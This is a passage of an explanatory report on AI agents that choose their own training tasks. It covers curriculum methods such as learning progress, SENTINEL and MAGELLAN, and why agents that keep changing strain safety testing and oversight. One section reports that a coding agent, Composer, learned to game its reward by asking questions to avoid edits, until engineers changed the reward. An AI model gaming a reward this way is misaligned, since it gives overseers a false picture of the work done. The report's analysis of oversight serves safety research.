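# Oversight risks when AI agents choose what skills to learn next

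## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose what it learns next?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as settling a customer's complaint or repairing a computer program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working "with little to no human oversight". People have usually decided what an agent is trained on. Engineers assemble a set of tasks, train the agent on them, test the result and release it. Some newer agents take over part of this work. They estimate where they are weak, pick or invent the next task to practise, and keep what they learn from it. Learning is self-directed when the agent, rather than a person, chooses the next task.

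Self-directed learning is narrower than recursive self-improvement, which Fortune's (2026) account of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people directing each step. An agent can choose its own practice tasks for months while its training method stays as its designers left it.

### What a learning agent consists of

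A present-day agent is built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from huge amounts of text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Engineers surround the model with more ordinary software, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold. The scaffold includes written instructions, a memory, tools such as a database search, and the logic that connects them. The paper counts a change to the model or the scaffold as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task at hand, so notes that the system discards at the end of a conversation do not qualify.

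Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The reward is a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, defines a task as *x* = (*E*, *u*, *c*). *E* is the environment, meaning the tools, the company's rules and a database in some starting state; *u* is what the customer wants and how the customer will behave; and *c* is a checker that reads the final database and what the agent told the customer, then returns 1 or 0. This checker is a verifier, meaning a program, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. An attempt, or rollout, is one run at the task from start to finish. The agent's competence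 is its probability of success on a given task at a given time, which trainers estimate from the share of attempts that succeed.

An agent's curriculum is the sequence of tasks it trains on. Its goal space is the set of all tasks it can pick or propose. Some agents also have a skill library, a store of procedures or code that they write and reuse without changing their weights.

### The learning loop

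Suppose that a shop's customer-service agent keeps failing refund cases. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the agent grants late refunds whenever a customer insists. One turn of the learning loop might run like this:

1. Propose a task. The new task features an invented customer with a 34-day-old receipt who will not take no for an answer.
2. Attempt it. The agent deals with this customer eight times, in a simulated copy of the shop's systems.
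3. Score it. After each conversation the verifier looks in the database to see whether the agent issued the refund.
4. Select a change. The training algorithm works out an adjustment to the weights that makes refusal likelier, or the agent drafts a note to itself to check the purchase date first.
5. Keep it. The system saves the new weights or the note, and the next turn begins with a slightly different agent.

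Step 4 works only when the attempts have different results. Many current systems, including SENTINEL, learn by comparing attempts at the same task. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375. Each success is then 0.625 above the average and each failure 0.375 below it, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. Researchers are interested in choosing tasks well because computing time spent on a task that is far too easy or far too hard is largely wasted.

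### Who decides at each step

A person, a fixed rule or the agent itself can choose what the agent learns next. Traditionally, people write a list of tasks before training starts, and the agent works through it. The list becomes less useful as the agent masters the tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained a banking agent this way for comparison, the share of task groups in which every attempt succeeded rose from 18.0% in the first half of training to 22.3% in the second. Their airline agent passed every attempt in 45.3% of its groups.

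SENTINEL uses a rule to decide what the agent practices next. A task counts as mastered if every attempt in a group succeeds, as never solved if at least two full groups produce no success, and as "frontier" otherwise. A separate language model, Kimi-K3, reads the transcripts and writes harder versions of the mastered tasks, easier versions of the unsolved ones, and new tasks based on the agent's mistakes on the frontier ones. It also proposes tasks for company rules that no existing task covers. In one mistake it found, similar to the refund example, a customer adds up their cash back wrongly and insists that the bank underpaid, and the agent gives in and files a dispute that the records do not support. The agent proposes no tasks itself, but its failures influence which tasks are written.

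On banking tasks held back for testing, SENTINEL's agent passed 60.8%, a modest improvement over the 55.8% passed by the agent with the fixed list. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because Wang and colleagues report the best saved version from each run. In a variant of the experiment, Kimi-K3 wrote all the extra tasks once, before training began, and the agent passed only 56.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from adapting the tasks to the agent as it changed.

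In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. The proposer might write a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program and records the output. The solver then has to work out a missing piece, which may be the output, the input or the program. The proposer receives no reward for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. The model trained without any questions or answers from people, and across tests of coding and mathematics it averaged 1.8 points above earlier models that had learned from human-selected problems. It chose its tasks within limits set by Zhao and colleagues, who fixed the types of task, the programming language and the reward formula.

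| Step | Fixed task list | SENTINEL | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a task | People, before training | A fixed rule picks the type; a second model writes the task | The agent |
| Attempt it | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Score it | A checker supplied with the task | A checker, using an outcome that the second model derives from company rules | Python |
| Select a change | A training algorithm that people chose | The same | The same |
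| Keep it | Automatic during training | Automatic during training | Automatic during training |

In Absolute Zero, the agent gains control of the top row and hardly any of the rest. It chooses what it learns, but saying that it controls its own learning would be an overstatement.

### Choosing what to learn and choosing how

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, offer a finer division into three functions, taken from the psychology of human learning. Self-assessment covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning suit it. Planning settles what to learn next and how. Evaluation checks whether the learning worked and revises the plan. They call each function intrinsic if the agent performs it and extrinsic if a mechanism designed by people does. The distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning, regardless of who wrote the code, so a function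 can be intrinsic even though people build every agent. In the shop, a script that counts failed refund cases and orders more of them is extrinsic, while an agent that reads its own transcripts and concludes that it gives in too easily is doing the self-assessment itself.

Two of their cases show the range. STaR, a 2022 method for training models to reason, has a model attempt problems with known answers and then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. All three functions lie outside the model. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps track of its own abilities, sets its own next tasks and saves what it learns as small programs in a skill library. It did better than versions that followed an outside curriculum, including one designed by experts. But the way it acquires skills never changes.

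More broadly, they find that self-improving agents rely mostly on fixed loops that people designed, and that few if any systems revise how they learn. More recent surveys give little reason to think this has changed. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration rather than the norm. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can produce better and better agents while its update strategy stays fixed.

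A fixed loop is useful to an overseer because it has known points at which to insert a check. Liu and van der Schaar regard its fixedness as a weakness. They expect fixed loops to fail when an agent moves into a new domain or becomes too capable for the method that trained it, and they want agents to take on more of the work. Their evidence for this is a handful of case studies, and they say the claim needs systematic testing. They do not favour complete autonomy either, because it could leave an agent stuck in unproductive practice or drifting away from what people need. They would prefer people and agents to share the three functions, for instance with people setting goals and limits and the agent managing its learning within them.

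### Learning in weights and learning in files

Where the agent stores a lesson matters a lot to anyone who wants to check it later. SENTINEL and Absolute Zero change the model's weights, while Voyager writes files and leaves the weights unchanged. According to Ren and colleagues, weight updates are slow and expensive and change the model's behaviour broadly, whereas scaffold updates are typically faster and easier to reverse.

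Suppose the shop's agent has learned the wrong lesson and now refuses every refund, including valid ones. If the lesson is a sentence in a memory file, a supervisor can read it, correct it or delete it. If it is in the weights, the supervisor has to infer the change from how the agent behaves. The simplest remedy is then to restore an earlier copy of the weights, which also erases everything useful the agent has learned since that copy was saved.

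What an agent learns can be risky even when it is stored as readable text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the risk of an agent adding skills to a library as medium and the risk of weight updates as very high, but it rates the risk of an agent editing its own standing instructions as high, even though these are plain text. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured the safety of agents that learn through memory alone, testing them every 20 learning steps, and found an early decline from which no model returned to its starting level. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) identifies one way that stored lessons do damage. A single wrong instruction, once saved, can affect many later decisions, even in situations quite unlike the one that produced it. An overseer could in principle read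 that instruction, but would first have to find it and recognise it as wrong.

Knowledge can also move between the two kinds of storage. Liu and colleagues describe SkillGym, a system that turns written procedures into training material, so that some of what the files contain ends up in the model's weights. Deleting a file afterwards would not remove what the model had already learned from it.

### The oversight problem

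A safety test describes the agent as it was when tested. If a model stays the same after release, the result still describes the model, even if people start using it in new ways. A learning agent keeps changing, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of risk, in which "adaptation itself becomes a source of safety change". Ordinary, harmless interactions can leave stored material that alters the agent's later decisions.

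Commercial products already change at a pace that strains periodic testing. The software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor ships a new version as often as every five hours, which at full speed would be more than 30 versions a week. Cursor runs a set of tests before each release, which shows that frequent testing is feasible, at least for a company that controls the whole process. It also needed monitoring. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The engineers saw that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

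Composer does not choose its tasks, however; its users do. When the curriculum follows the agent's weaknesses, or the agent writes it, the overseer can no longer tell from a list of tasks how the agent will change, and a test that covers the original tasks may miss skills the agent has practised since. SENTINEL shows how quickly such a list can go out of date, even within one bank's customer service. In its first 29 rounds of task-writing, it identified 47 types of mistake, none of them from a list drawn up in advance. By the 45th training step, the agent had practised on 78 tasks that did not exist when training began, so an overseer who had approved every original task would have seen none of them.

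## How do agents find their weak points and pick the next task?

An agent that picks its own practice needs a rule for choosing the next task based on its past attempts. Language-model agents now use rules based on how fast the agent's competence is changing, how often it currently succeeds, transcripts of its failed attempts, or what its skill library lacks.

The shop's customer-service agent makes a convenient test case. Suppose its developers measured its competence on five tasks at the start of a week and again at the end:

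| Task | Competence before | Competence now |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Refuse a late refund | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Settle a dispute over several orders | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Send a refund to a closed card | 0 | 0 |
| Change a delivery address | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The agent has little left to learn about order look-ups. It is improving fast on late refunds and slowly on disputes. The fourth task is impossible because the shop's software cannot send money to a closed card. The agent has got worse at address changes, perhaps because practice in refusing refunds has made it too ready to refuse everything. Researchers call it transfer when practice on one task changes competence on another, and it can help or harm.

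### Learning progress

The idea of following one's own improvement comes from developmental robotics, a field that uses robots to study how children learn. Early curious robots had two models, one that predicted the result of each action and another that predicted how wrong the first would be. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) explains that the simplest way to use such a pair is to take whichever action has the largest predicted error. This leads the robot to new things that it does not yet understand, but it can also trap the robot on things that stay unpredictable however long it studies them. A robot in front of a television tuned to static might never leave, because each new pattern of dots is as surprising as the last and the robot learns nothing from them.

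Learning progress avoids this trap by rewarding the drop in prediction error instead of its size. Errors about static never fall, so the robot stops seeking it out, as it does with anything it already predicts well. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, credits the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991 and his own with Frédéric Kaplan in 2003. Later studies, including one by Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer in 2013, moved from predictions to skills by having the robot set its own goals and track how much better it was getting at reaching them. Newer methods still use prediction error but correct for noise. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes one that compares the robot's current predictions with those of a copy that updates more slowly, and another that learns how much error to expect and rewards only departures from it.

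Oudeyer describes an experiment by Sébastien Forestier and colleagues that shows what learning progress can do. A humanoid robot sits among objects. It can learn to control some of them but not others, such as another robot moving about. A ball lies out of reach, and the robot can move it only by pushing a joystick that steers a toy crane, which pushes the ball. If an engineer simply rewarded ball movement, learning would take a very long time, because random arm movements almost never work the joystick in the right way and the reward would stay at zero.

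Forestier and colleagues instead let the robot set itself goals for every object and practise wherever it was improving most. It began with its own hand and knocked the joystick by accident, and the learning method made use of such accidents. The robot then progressed fastest with the joystick, then with the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball without having been told that the ball mattered. This sequence depended on the layout of the room, where each easy skill happened to lead to a harder one.

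For an agent whose attempts either succeed or fail, progress is the difference between two probabilities. Write *p*(*g*, *t*) for the agent's competence on task *g* after *t* episodes of training. What matters is how much another *k* episodes of practice would add:

progress(*g*) = *p*(*g*, *t* + *k*) − *p*(*g*, *t*)

Nobody can measure this in advance. Most systems therefore use recent progress as a stand-in, according to Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a paper on language-model agents that choose among thousands of goals:

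progress(*g*) ≈ *p*(*g*, *t*) − *p*(*g*, *t* − *k*)

The stand-in is reliable only if the agent keeps improving on the tasks where it has been improving, so it misleads when progress is about to start or stop. If the shop's agent jumped from 0.40 to 0.97 on late refunds, it would have almost nothing left to gain there, but late refunds would top the list until the next measurement. A task the agent is about to learn has a record of 0 and 0, the same as an impossible task.

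Gaven and colleagues also drop the minus sign from negative results, as Baranes and Oudeyer did before them. This gives absolute learning progress:

ALP(*g*) = | *p*(*g*, *t*) − *p*(*g*, *t* − *k*) |

Using absolute progress matters most for skills that are getting worse. Address changes have a progress of −0.14, so an agent that followed ordinary learning progress would not practice them even as they got worse. Their absolute progress is 0.14, the second highest of the five skills.

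The last step turns these scores into choices. Always taking the top task would be risky, because the agent would stop collecting evidence about the others. A common solution is to sample tasks in proportion to their scores most of the time and uniformly at random for the rest. With *n* tasks and a random share of ε, each task's share of practice is

share(*g*) = (1 − ε) × ALP(*g*) / (sum of ALP over all tasks) + ε / *n*

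In the example the five scores are 0.01, 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0.14, which add up to 0.40. If ε is 0.2, each task first gets 4%, and the remaining 80% is divided in proportion to the scores. Late refunds account for half of the total score, so they get 40% plus 4%, or 44%. Address changes get 32%, disputes 14%, order look-ups 6% and closed-card refunds 4%. The 4% for closed-card refunds is wasted for now, but it would let the agent find out if a software update made them possible.

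### How MAGELLAN estimates competence

The calculation above needs two measurements of competence for every task, which is easy for five tasks but takes a great deal of computation for thousands. Gaven and colleagues worked with Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions, because the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and then feed the herbivore to the cub. The training set had 25,000 goals, about 80% of which were impossible, often for reasons that take some thought to see. For example, one goal might be to grow a coyote in a scene with seeds and a calf but no water.

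Testing every goal eight times would take 200,000 attempts for a single set of measurements, in a training run of 500,000 episodes. Updating the estimate for a goal only when the agent practises it takes fewer attempts, but misses changes that come from practising other goals. Experts can also sort the goals into groups and track each group's average, but they have to know the right groups in advance, and the average can hide large differences within a group.

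MAGELLAN has the agent's own language model estimate the figures instead. It works like this:

1. Read the goal. The system gives the language model the text of a goal and a description of the scene.
2. Predict success. A small extra network takes the model's internal representation of that text and turns it into a probability of success.
3. Correct the prediction. As the agent makes real attempts, training adjusts the estimator so that its predictions match the results. It learns from the latest 5,000 attempts and draws most heavily on the newest.
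4. Keep old copies. The system saves the estimator each time it changes and holds on to the last 100 versions.
5. Compare. For each goal, the system subtracts the oldest version's prediction from the newest version's and ignores the sign. The result is the estimated absolute learning progress.
6. Choose. The system samples a goal in proportion to this estimate, or at random with probability ε. At the start ε is 1, so every choice is random, and it falls to 0.2 as the estimates become useful.

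The language model represents similar goals in similar ways. If the shop's agent fails several times to refund a closed debit card, the estimate for closed credit cards will drop too, although the agent has never tried one. Gaven and colleagues found that this worked poorly when they froze the model and trained only the extra network, so the model's representation of the goals has to change during training. They also gave the estimator and the acting agent separate sets of adjustable weights, which made training more stable.

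With this method, the agent mastered every type of achievable goal in Little-Zoo. However, it had only 248 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their experiments to open-ended learning in the real world.

Any method of this kind can also mistake noise for progress. Suppose competence on a task stays at exactly 0.50, and a simple estimator compares the success rate over 100 earlier attempts with the rate over 100 later ones. The two rates will usually differ by chance. Absolute learning progress ignores the sign of these differences, so they do not cancel out, and on average the task will seem to have moved by almost 0.06. That is slightly more than the real improvement on disputes in the example. The error is largest for tasks of middling difficulty and zero for tasks that always succeed or always fail, so a noisy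 estimator shifts practice towards tasks of middling difficulty. MAGELLAN reduces the problem by pooling evidence from similar goals and by training on results from several recent versions of the agent.

### Learnability

Learning progress compares two points in time. A learnability reward needs only one, because it scores a task by how often the agent solves it now. In Absolute Zero, where a single model both invents tasks and attempts them, Zhao and colleagues have the solver make *n* attempts at each new task and calculate its success rate, *s*. The proposer's reward is then

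reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and otherwise reward = 1 − *s*

The reward for a task rises as the solver succeeds less often, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds. Over eight attempts, a task solved seven times earns 0.125, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved only once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding tasks of "moderate difficulty" the most, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver rarely gets right.

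The limited number of attempts weakens this incentive to propose very hard tasks. If the agent can solve a task only once in a hundred tries, it will usually fail all eight attempts, and the task will earn no reward. If the agent's true success rate on a task is *p*, the average reward over many groups of *n* attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest when *p* is about 0.26, or roughly two successes in eight. With 64 attempts, it is highest at about 0.06. A developer who uses more attempts to measure success rates accurately will therefore also push the proposer towards harder tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

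The proposer writes each new task itself, from a prompt that contains a few earlier tasks of the same type and an instruction to write something different. The system then uses Python to check that the new program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice in a row. The proposer loses a full point if its proposal fails these checks. The system stores every valid task, even if it earned no reward, and draws the examples for later prompts from this store. Training then updates the model as both proposer and solver together, so that it becomes better at solving tasks and more likely to write the kind of task that scored well.

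It is uncertain how much the formula itself contributes. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained and just asked the current model for new tasks, the average test score fell by only 1.4 points. They tested this on only one model, but the result suggests that a steady supply of fresh, checkable tasks helped more than the reward for choosing them well.

The reward is meant to capture how much the agent would improve by practising a task, but success rate is an imperfect guide to that. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles a large number through hundreds of steps and reports whether the result is odd or even. The solver cannot follow the steps, so it guesses and is right about half the time. The task would keep earning a reward of about 0.5 while teaching the solver nothing, much like the television static. The check for repeatable output would not reject the task,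 because the program gives the same output every time. A reward based on learning progress would be close to zero for the same task, apart from noise.

Another way to avoid the extremes is to set a lower and an upper limit on difficulty and treat everything between them alike. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains an agent this way in small grid worlds. One program searches each world for hard goals, a second predicts their difficulty, and the system picks at random among the goals within the limits. If the shop's agent used limits of 0.1 and 0.9, late refunds, disputes and address changes would each have a one-in-three chance of being picked.

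Pappalardo also measures difficulty differently. The agent gets several episodes at the same goal, and only the last few count towards its success rate. A goal that the agent fails at first but achieves after a few tries therefore counts as easy. This moves the curriculum towards harder goals than a test of immediate performance would.

### Failure diagnosis

A success rate shows that an agent is failing but not why. SENTINEL therefore uses success rates only to sort tasks into mastered, partly solved and never solved. Wang and colleagues then have Kimi-K3, the model that reads the transcripts, describe the situation, the correct behaviour, the company rule that determines it, and the agent's mistake. The next task is based on this description.

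When the agent has mastered a task, Kimi-K3 identifies the mistake that the agent has learned to avoid and writes a harder variant that makes the mistake more tempting. In one banking task, the agent works out a customer's savings rate. In the harder variant, the balance is below the $10,000 threshold for the higher rate during half the month, but the customer insists on getting that rate for the whole month.

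When the agent has never solved a task, Kimi-K3 first decides whether the agent or the task is at fault, since no agent could solve a task with contradictory records. If the agent is at fault, Kimi-K3 finds the step where it goes wrong and builds an easier task around that step. In one case, a customer has locked a debit card by entering the wrong PIN. The agent should refuse to unlock the card, and should instead close it and order a replacement, but it also wrongly promises express delivery and a premium design at no charge. In the easier variant, the customer only wants a new card. After the agent has mastered this, it gets harder variants that lead back towards the original task.

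Most of the new material comes from partly solved tasks. In one, a customer asks the agent to check November's cash-machine fees on three accounts, which contain nine errors. The agent passed one attempt in eight. Kimi-K3 noticed that the agent would find most of the errors but miss one, such as a $15 fee on a $400 foreign withdrawal that should have cost 3%, or $12. It then wrote a task in which a customer points out one obvious error, a $3 fee that appears twice, and asks for a check of all the other fees, so an agent that stops at the obvious error fails.

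The agent passed five to seven of every eight attempts at the new task until it mastered it. Practice helped with one mistake on the original task, where successes rose from one in eight attempts to five, then slipped to four. Later a different mistake caused failures. The agent began to miscount the free withdrawals on one account, and by the 42nd training step it passed only two of eight attempts.

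An agent's failures can reveal weaknesses only in situations it has already met. On SENTINEL's fourth path, exploration, Kimi-K3 receives a count of the training tasks that use each company rule and writes tasks for the neglected rules. Wang and colleagues limit exploration to one task in every third round of task-writing, so that most practice still targets mistakes the agent has made.

In the main banking experiment each round had room for four new tasks, and SENTINEL had to divide them among the paths. It treats this as a bandit problem, named after the gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. A path scores a hit when one of its tasks produces a group of attempts with both successes and failures. It scores a miss when every attempt in a group succeeds, or when two groups go by without a mixed result. If a path has *h* hits and *m* misses among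 its last 30 settled tasks, its hit rate is

*r* = (*h* + 2) / (*h* + *m* + 4)

and its chance of supplying the next task is

*P* = 0.9 × *r* / (sum of *r* over the available paths) + 0.1 / (number of available paths)

The added constants give a new path a hit rate of one half, so that a single bad result does not rule it out. The final term ensures that every available path can still be chosen after a poor run. Late in the banking experiment, the path for partly solved tasks had 27 hits out of 30, for a hit rate of 29/34, or 0.85. If the easier and harder paths both had hit rates of 0.50 and no exploration were applied in that round, the partly solved path would supply about 45% of the new tasks, and the other two would split the rest equally.

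SENTINEL uses a second formula to choose which of the generated tasks the agent practises. The chance that a task comes up is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's recent success rate on it. This chance is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls evenly on both sides, so it fits the phrase "moderate difficulty" much better than the Absolute Zero reward does. SENTINEL adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each task's record, so untried tasks start at 0.5. It drops mastered tasks and brings back unsolved ones at most twice, ten training steps after the last try.

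SENTINEL has no close equivalent of absolute learning progress. It responds to forgetting only when the agent fails every attempt in a group at a task after passing at least half of a recent group. A gradual decline, like the one in address changes, would not trigger this response.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis helps by having Kimi-K3 write new tasks without seeing any transcripts. The agent then did no better than one that trained on the fixed list. It scored five percentage points below full SENTINEL, a difference of six attempts out of 120, so the test scores alone are weak evidence that diagnosis helps. The training records also support diagnosis, since about half of the attempt groups on the undiagnosed tasks had mixed results, compared with 57% to 69% on the diagnosed ones. Using only the path for partly solved tasks lowered the agent's score by just one attempt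 in 120, so there is little evidence so far that the other three paths improve the final score.

The quality of the diagnosis also depends on the model that makes it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Kimi-K3's abilities limit what SENTINEL can generate, and suggest that an agent may have to write its own tasks to get past that limit.

### Gaps in the skill library

An agent that stores its skills as files can also look for gaps in that collection. *EvoDS* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-science agent that notices a gap when a job requires a skill it does not have. A manager agent breaks the job into subtasks and hands each one to a specialist in data cleaning, feature engineering, modelling, visualisation or debugging. If the specialist's existing skills don't cover a subtask, it writes a new skill, consisting of a name, a description and code, and tries it out immediately.

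EvoDS discards skills that crash or return invalid output and puts the others in a temporary store. A skill joins the specialist's permanent set once the specialist has generated it three times:

keep skill *a* if count(*a*) ≥ 3

The threshold is a rough measure of demand, and it stops the library from filling up with code that the agent needed only once. Yang and colleagues identify skills by name, so two skills that do the same job under different names would presumably count separately. The agent does not practise skills before it needs them, so what it learns depends on the jobs people give it and how the manager divides them up.

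An agent can also search for gaps in its spare time. Suppose that its library sorts skills into categories and records how often the agent uses each one. A planner can then give every candidate skill a score out of 10 on four scales and combine them, for instance as

score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty

The breadth score is higher for categories with few skills. If a category has *s* skills and the average category has *a*, breadth can be 10 × (1 − *s* / (*a* + 1)), with a minimum of zero. The depth score is higher for improvements to skills the agent uses often. If the agent has used a skill *u* times and its most-used skill *v* times, depth can be 10 × *u* / (*v* + 1). The language model itself estimates usefulness and novelty.

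Say the shop's agent has twelve skills for refunds, three for deliveries and none for fraud, an average of five per category. The breadth score is 0 for refunds, 5 for deliveries and 10 for fraud. One candidate is a new skill for spotting stolen cards, which the model rates 6 for usefulness and 7 for novelty, giving a total of 6.2. Another is an improvement to the agent's most popular refund skill, which it has used 39 times. This scores 9.75 for depth, and the model rates it 8 for usefulness and 2 for novelty, but its total is 4.75. The agent would spend its spare time learning about fraud, even if no customer had ever mentioned it.

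Half of the weight in this formula rests on the model's own ratings of usefulness and novelty. The planner can check those ratings against experience, for example by cutting a scale's weight by a tenth when it has led to a highly rated skill that the agent then hardly uses. The formula does not include competence, so a popular refund skill that fails four times in five would get the same depth score as one that always works.

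### One record, different next tasks

The selection rules give quite different answers for the shop's five tasks:

| Task | Share of practice under absolute learning progress | Learnability reward, 1 − *p* | *p* × (1 − *p*) | SENTINEL's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 6% | 0.01 | 0.01 | Write a harder variant |
| Refuse a late refund | 44% | 0.40 | 0.24 | Write new tasks based on the mistakes |
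| Settle a dispute | 14% | 0.90 | 0.09 | Write new tasks based on the mistakes |
| Refund to a closed card | 4% | 0 | 0 | Diagnose the task as faulty |
| Change an address | 32% | 0.34 | 0.22 | Write new tasks based on the mistakes |

An agent that followed absolute learning progress would work mainly on late refunds and spend only 14% of its practice on disputes. The learnability reward, however, is highest for disputes, where the agent fails nine times in ten. It remains highest after accounting for groups of eight attempts that all fail, averaging 0.47 for disputes and 0.40 for late refunds. A proposer trained on this reward would learn to write more tasks like the disputes.

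SENTINEL's response to the disputes depends partly on luck. At a competence of 0.10, the agent has a 19% chance of failing its first 16 attempts. SENTINEL would then class the task as never solved and break it down into something easier. The closed-card refund gets almost no practice under any of the formulas, but developers would learn that the task is impossible only from the diagnosis. A search for gaps in the library would not use these figures.

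Absolute learning progress and *p* × (1 − *p*) put the five tasks in nearly the same order here, but for different reasons. Address changes rank second on absolute learning progress because the agent is getting worse at them, and second on *p* × (1 − *p*) because it now succeeds about two times in three. If competence had stayed at 0.66 all week, their share of practice under absolute learning progress would be the 4% floor instead of 32%, but their *p* × (1 − *p*) score would be the same. Absolute learning progress also depends on how far back the comparison goes. If the agent's competence at address changes had been 0.66 a month ago, risen to 0.80 by last week and then fallen back, a weekly comparison would lead to a lot of practice and a monthly one to almost none.

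## Can overseers predict which skills an agent will pursue?

If overseers knew what an agent was about to practise, they could write tests for the skill before the agent had it. Research on learning progress suggests that an agent would mostly practise skills just within its reach, where its competence changes fastest. It would drop tasks it has mastered and ignore impossible ones, since neither brings progress. It would also learn skills in prerequisite order, because it can't make progress on an advanced skill until it has the simpler ones that skill depends on. The robot that mastered a joystick, then a crane, and finally moved the ball fits this pattern. People may fit it too. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people free to choose among learning activities tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to do next.

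### The forecast in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues' text game, Little-Zoo, is a convenient place to check the forecast because its prerequisites are explicit, from plant to herbivore to carnivore. The harder goals are also much rarer:

| Type of goal | Share of the 25,000 goals | Fewest actions needed | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 | 3 |
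| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 | 6 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 | 11 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 | 15 |

Gaven and colleagues trained the same small model under four ways of choosing goals. One picked goals at random. Another tracked progress on each goal separately. A third tracked average progress within groups drawn up by experts, one of which contained all the impossible goals. The fourth was MAGELLAN. The researchers ran each method eight times, using different random seeds, for 500,000 episodes per run. They tested the agent every 5,000 episodes on 64 goals of each possible type and counted a type as mastered once the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

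| How the agent chose goals | Expert groups needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | No | Did not master all four types |
| Progress on each goal separately | No | Never mastered carnivores |
| Progress within expert groups | Yes | Mastered all four types, fastest |
| MAGELLAN | No | Mastered all four types |

All four methods did about equally well on grasping but differed on the harder goals. Choosing goals at random would give the agent only about 500 attempts at carnivore goals during training. The agent that tracked each goal separately tended to get stuck on one type of goal before moving to the next. Averaged over the entire run, its success rate on goals held back from training was 98% for grasping, 78% for plants, 34% for herbivores and zero for carnivores.

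With MAGELLAN, the agent mastered grasping, then plants, then herbivores, then carnivores, as predicted, and the other seeds showed the same pattern. This is weak evidence for the theory. The recipe for a lion contains the recipe for a cow, which contains the recipe for a plant, so almost any learner would acquire them in that order. This order could be predicted from the rules of the game, without the idea of learning progress.

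An overseer would have found it harder to predict how far the agent would get, which depended on the selection method and even on details of its design. When MAGELLAN and the acting agent shared one set of adjustable weights, the agent got no further than herbivores. When MAGELLAN used a frozen language model, the agent stopped at plants. An overseer who knew the tasks and the general method would have predicted the order correctly but could easily have been wrong about whether the agent would ever grow a carnivore.

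Impossible tasks do not drop out completely, as forecast above, because MAGELLAN still chooses a fifth of its goals at random at the end of training. Four-fifths of those random picks are impossible, so about 16% of the agent's practice still goes to goals it can never achieve.

A more serious problem is that progress sometimes disappears before the agent has finished learning. After 50,000 episodes, one MAGELLAN agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no measurable progress on anything. By 150,000 episodes, it was making rapid progress on growing carnivores. An overseer watching the progress figures during the lull might have concluded that the agent had learned all it could. The figures did not show which skill would come next, and the agent had to find it by trying goals at random.

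Gaven and colleagues give reasons for not generalising from Little-Zoo to the real world. Another reason is that Little-Zoo's skills build on one another in a neat order. A customer-service agent's tasks overlap in many ways, and nobody has fully mapped which ones depend on which.

### Why the fastest progress can be the wrong target

An overseer's forecast also assumes that the agent will go on following its recent progress. There are good reasons for a designer, or a capable agent, to stop doing so. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out when an agent does best by always practising the task on which it would improve most. They give three conditions that together are enough:

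1. Equal importance. Every task counts the same towards the final goal.
2. No immediate effect on other tasks. Practising one task leaves competence on all the others unchanged.
3. No effect on later learning. Practising a task now does not make any future practice more or less productive.

If the designer knows how much each task matters, the agent can easily account for unequal importance by multiplying expected progress by importance. The other two conditions are harder to deal with. Most agents use one neural network for everything, so an adjustment that improves one skill can change many others. And a curriculum is useful largely because some skills make others easier to learn.

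Without these conditions, the value of practising a task *m* has three parts:

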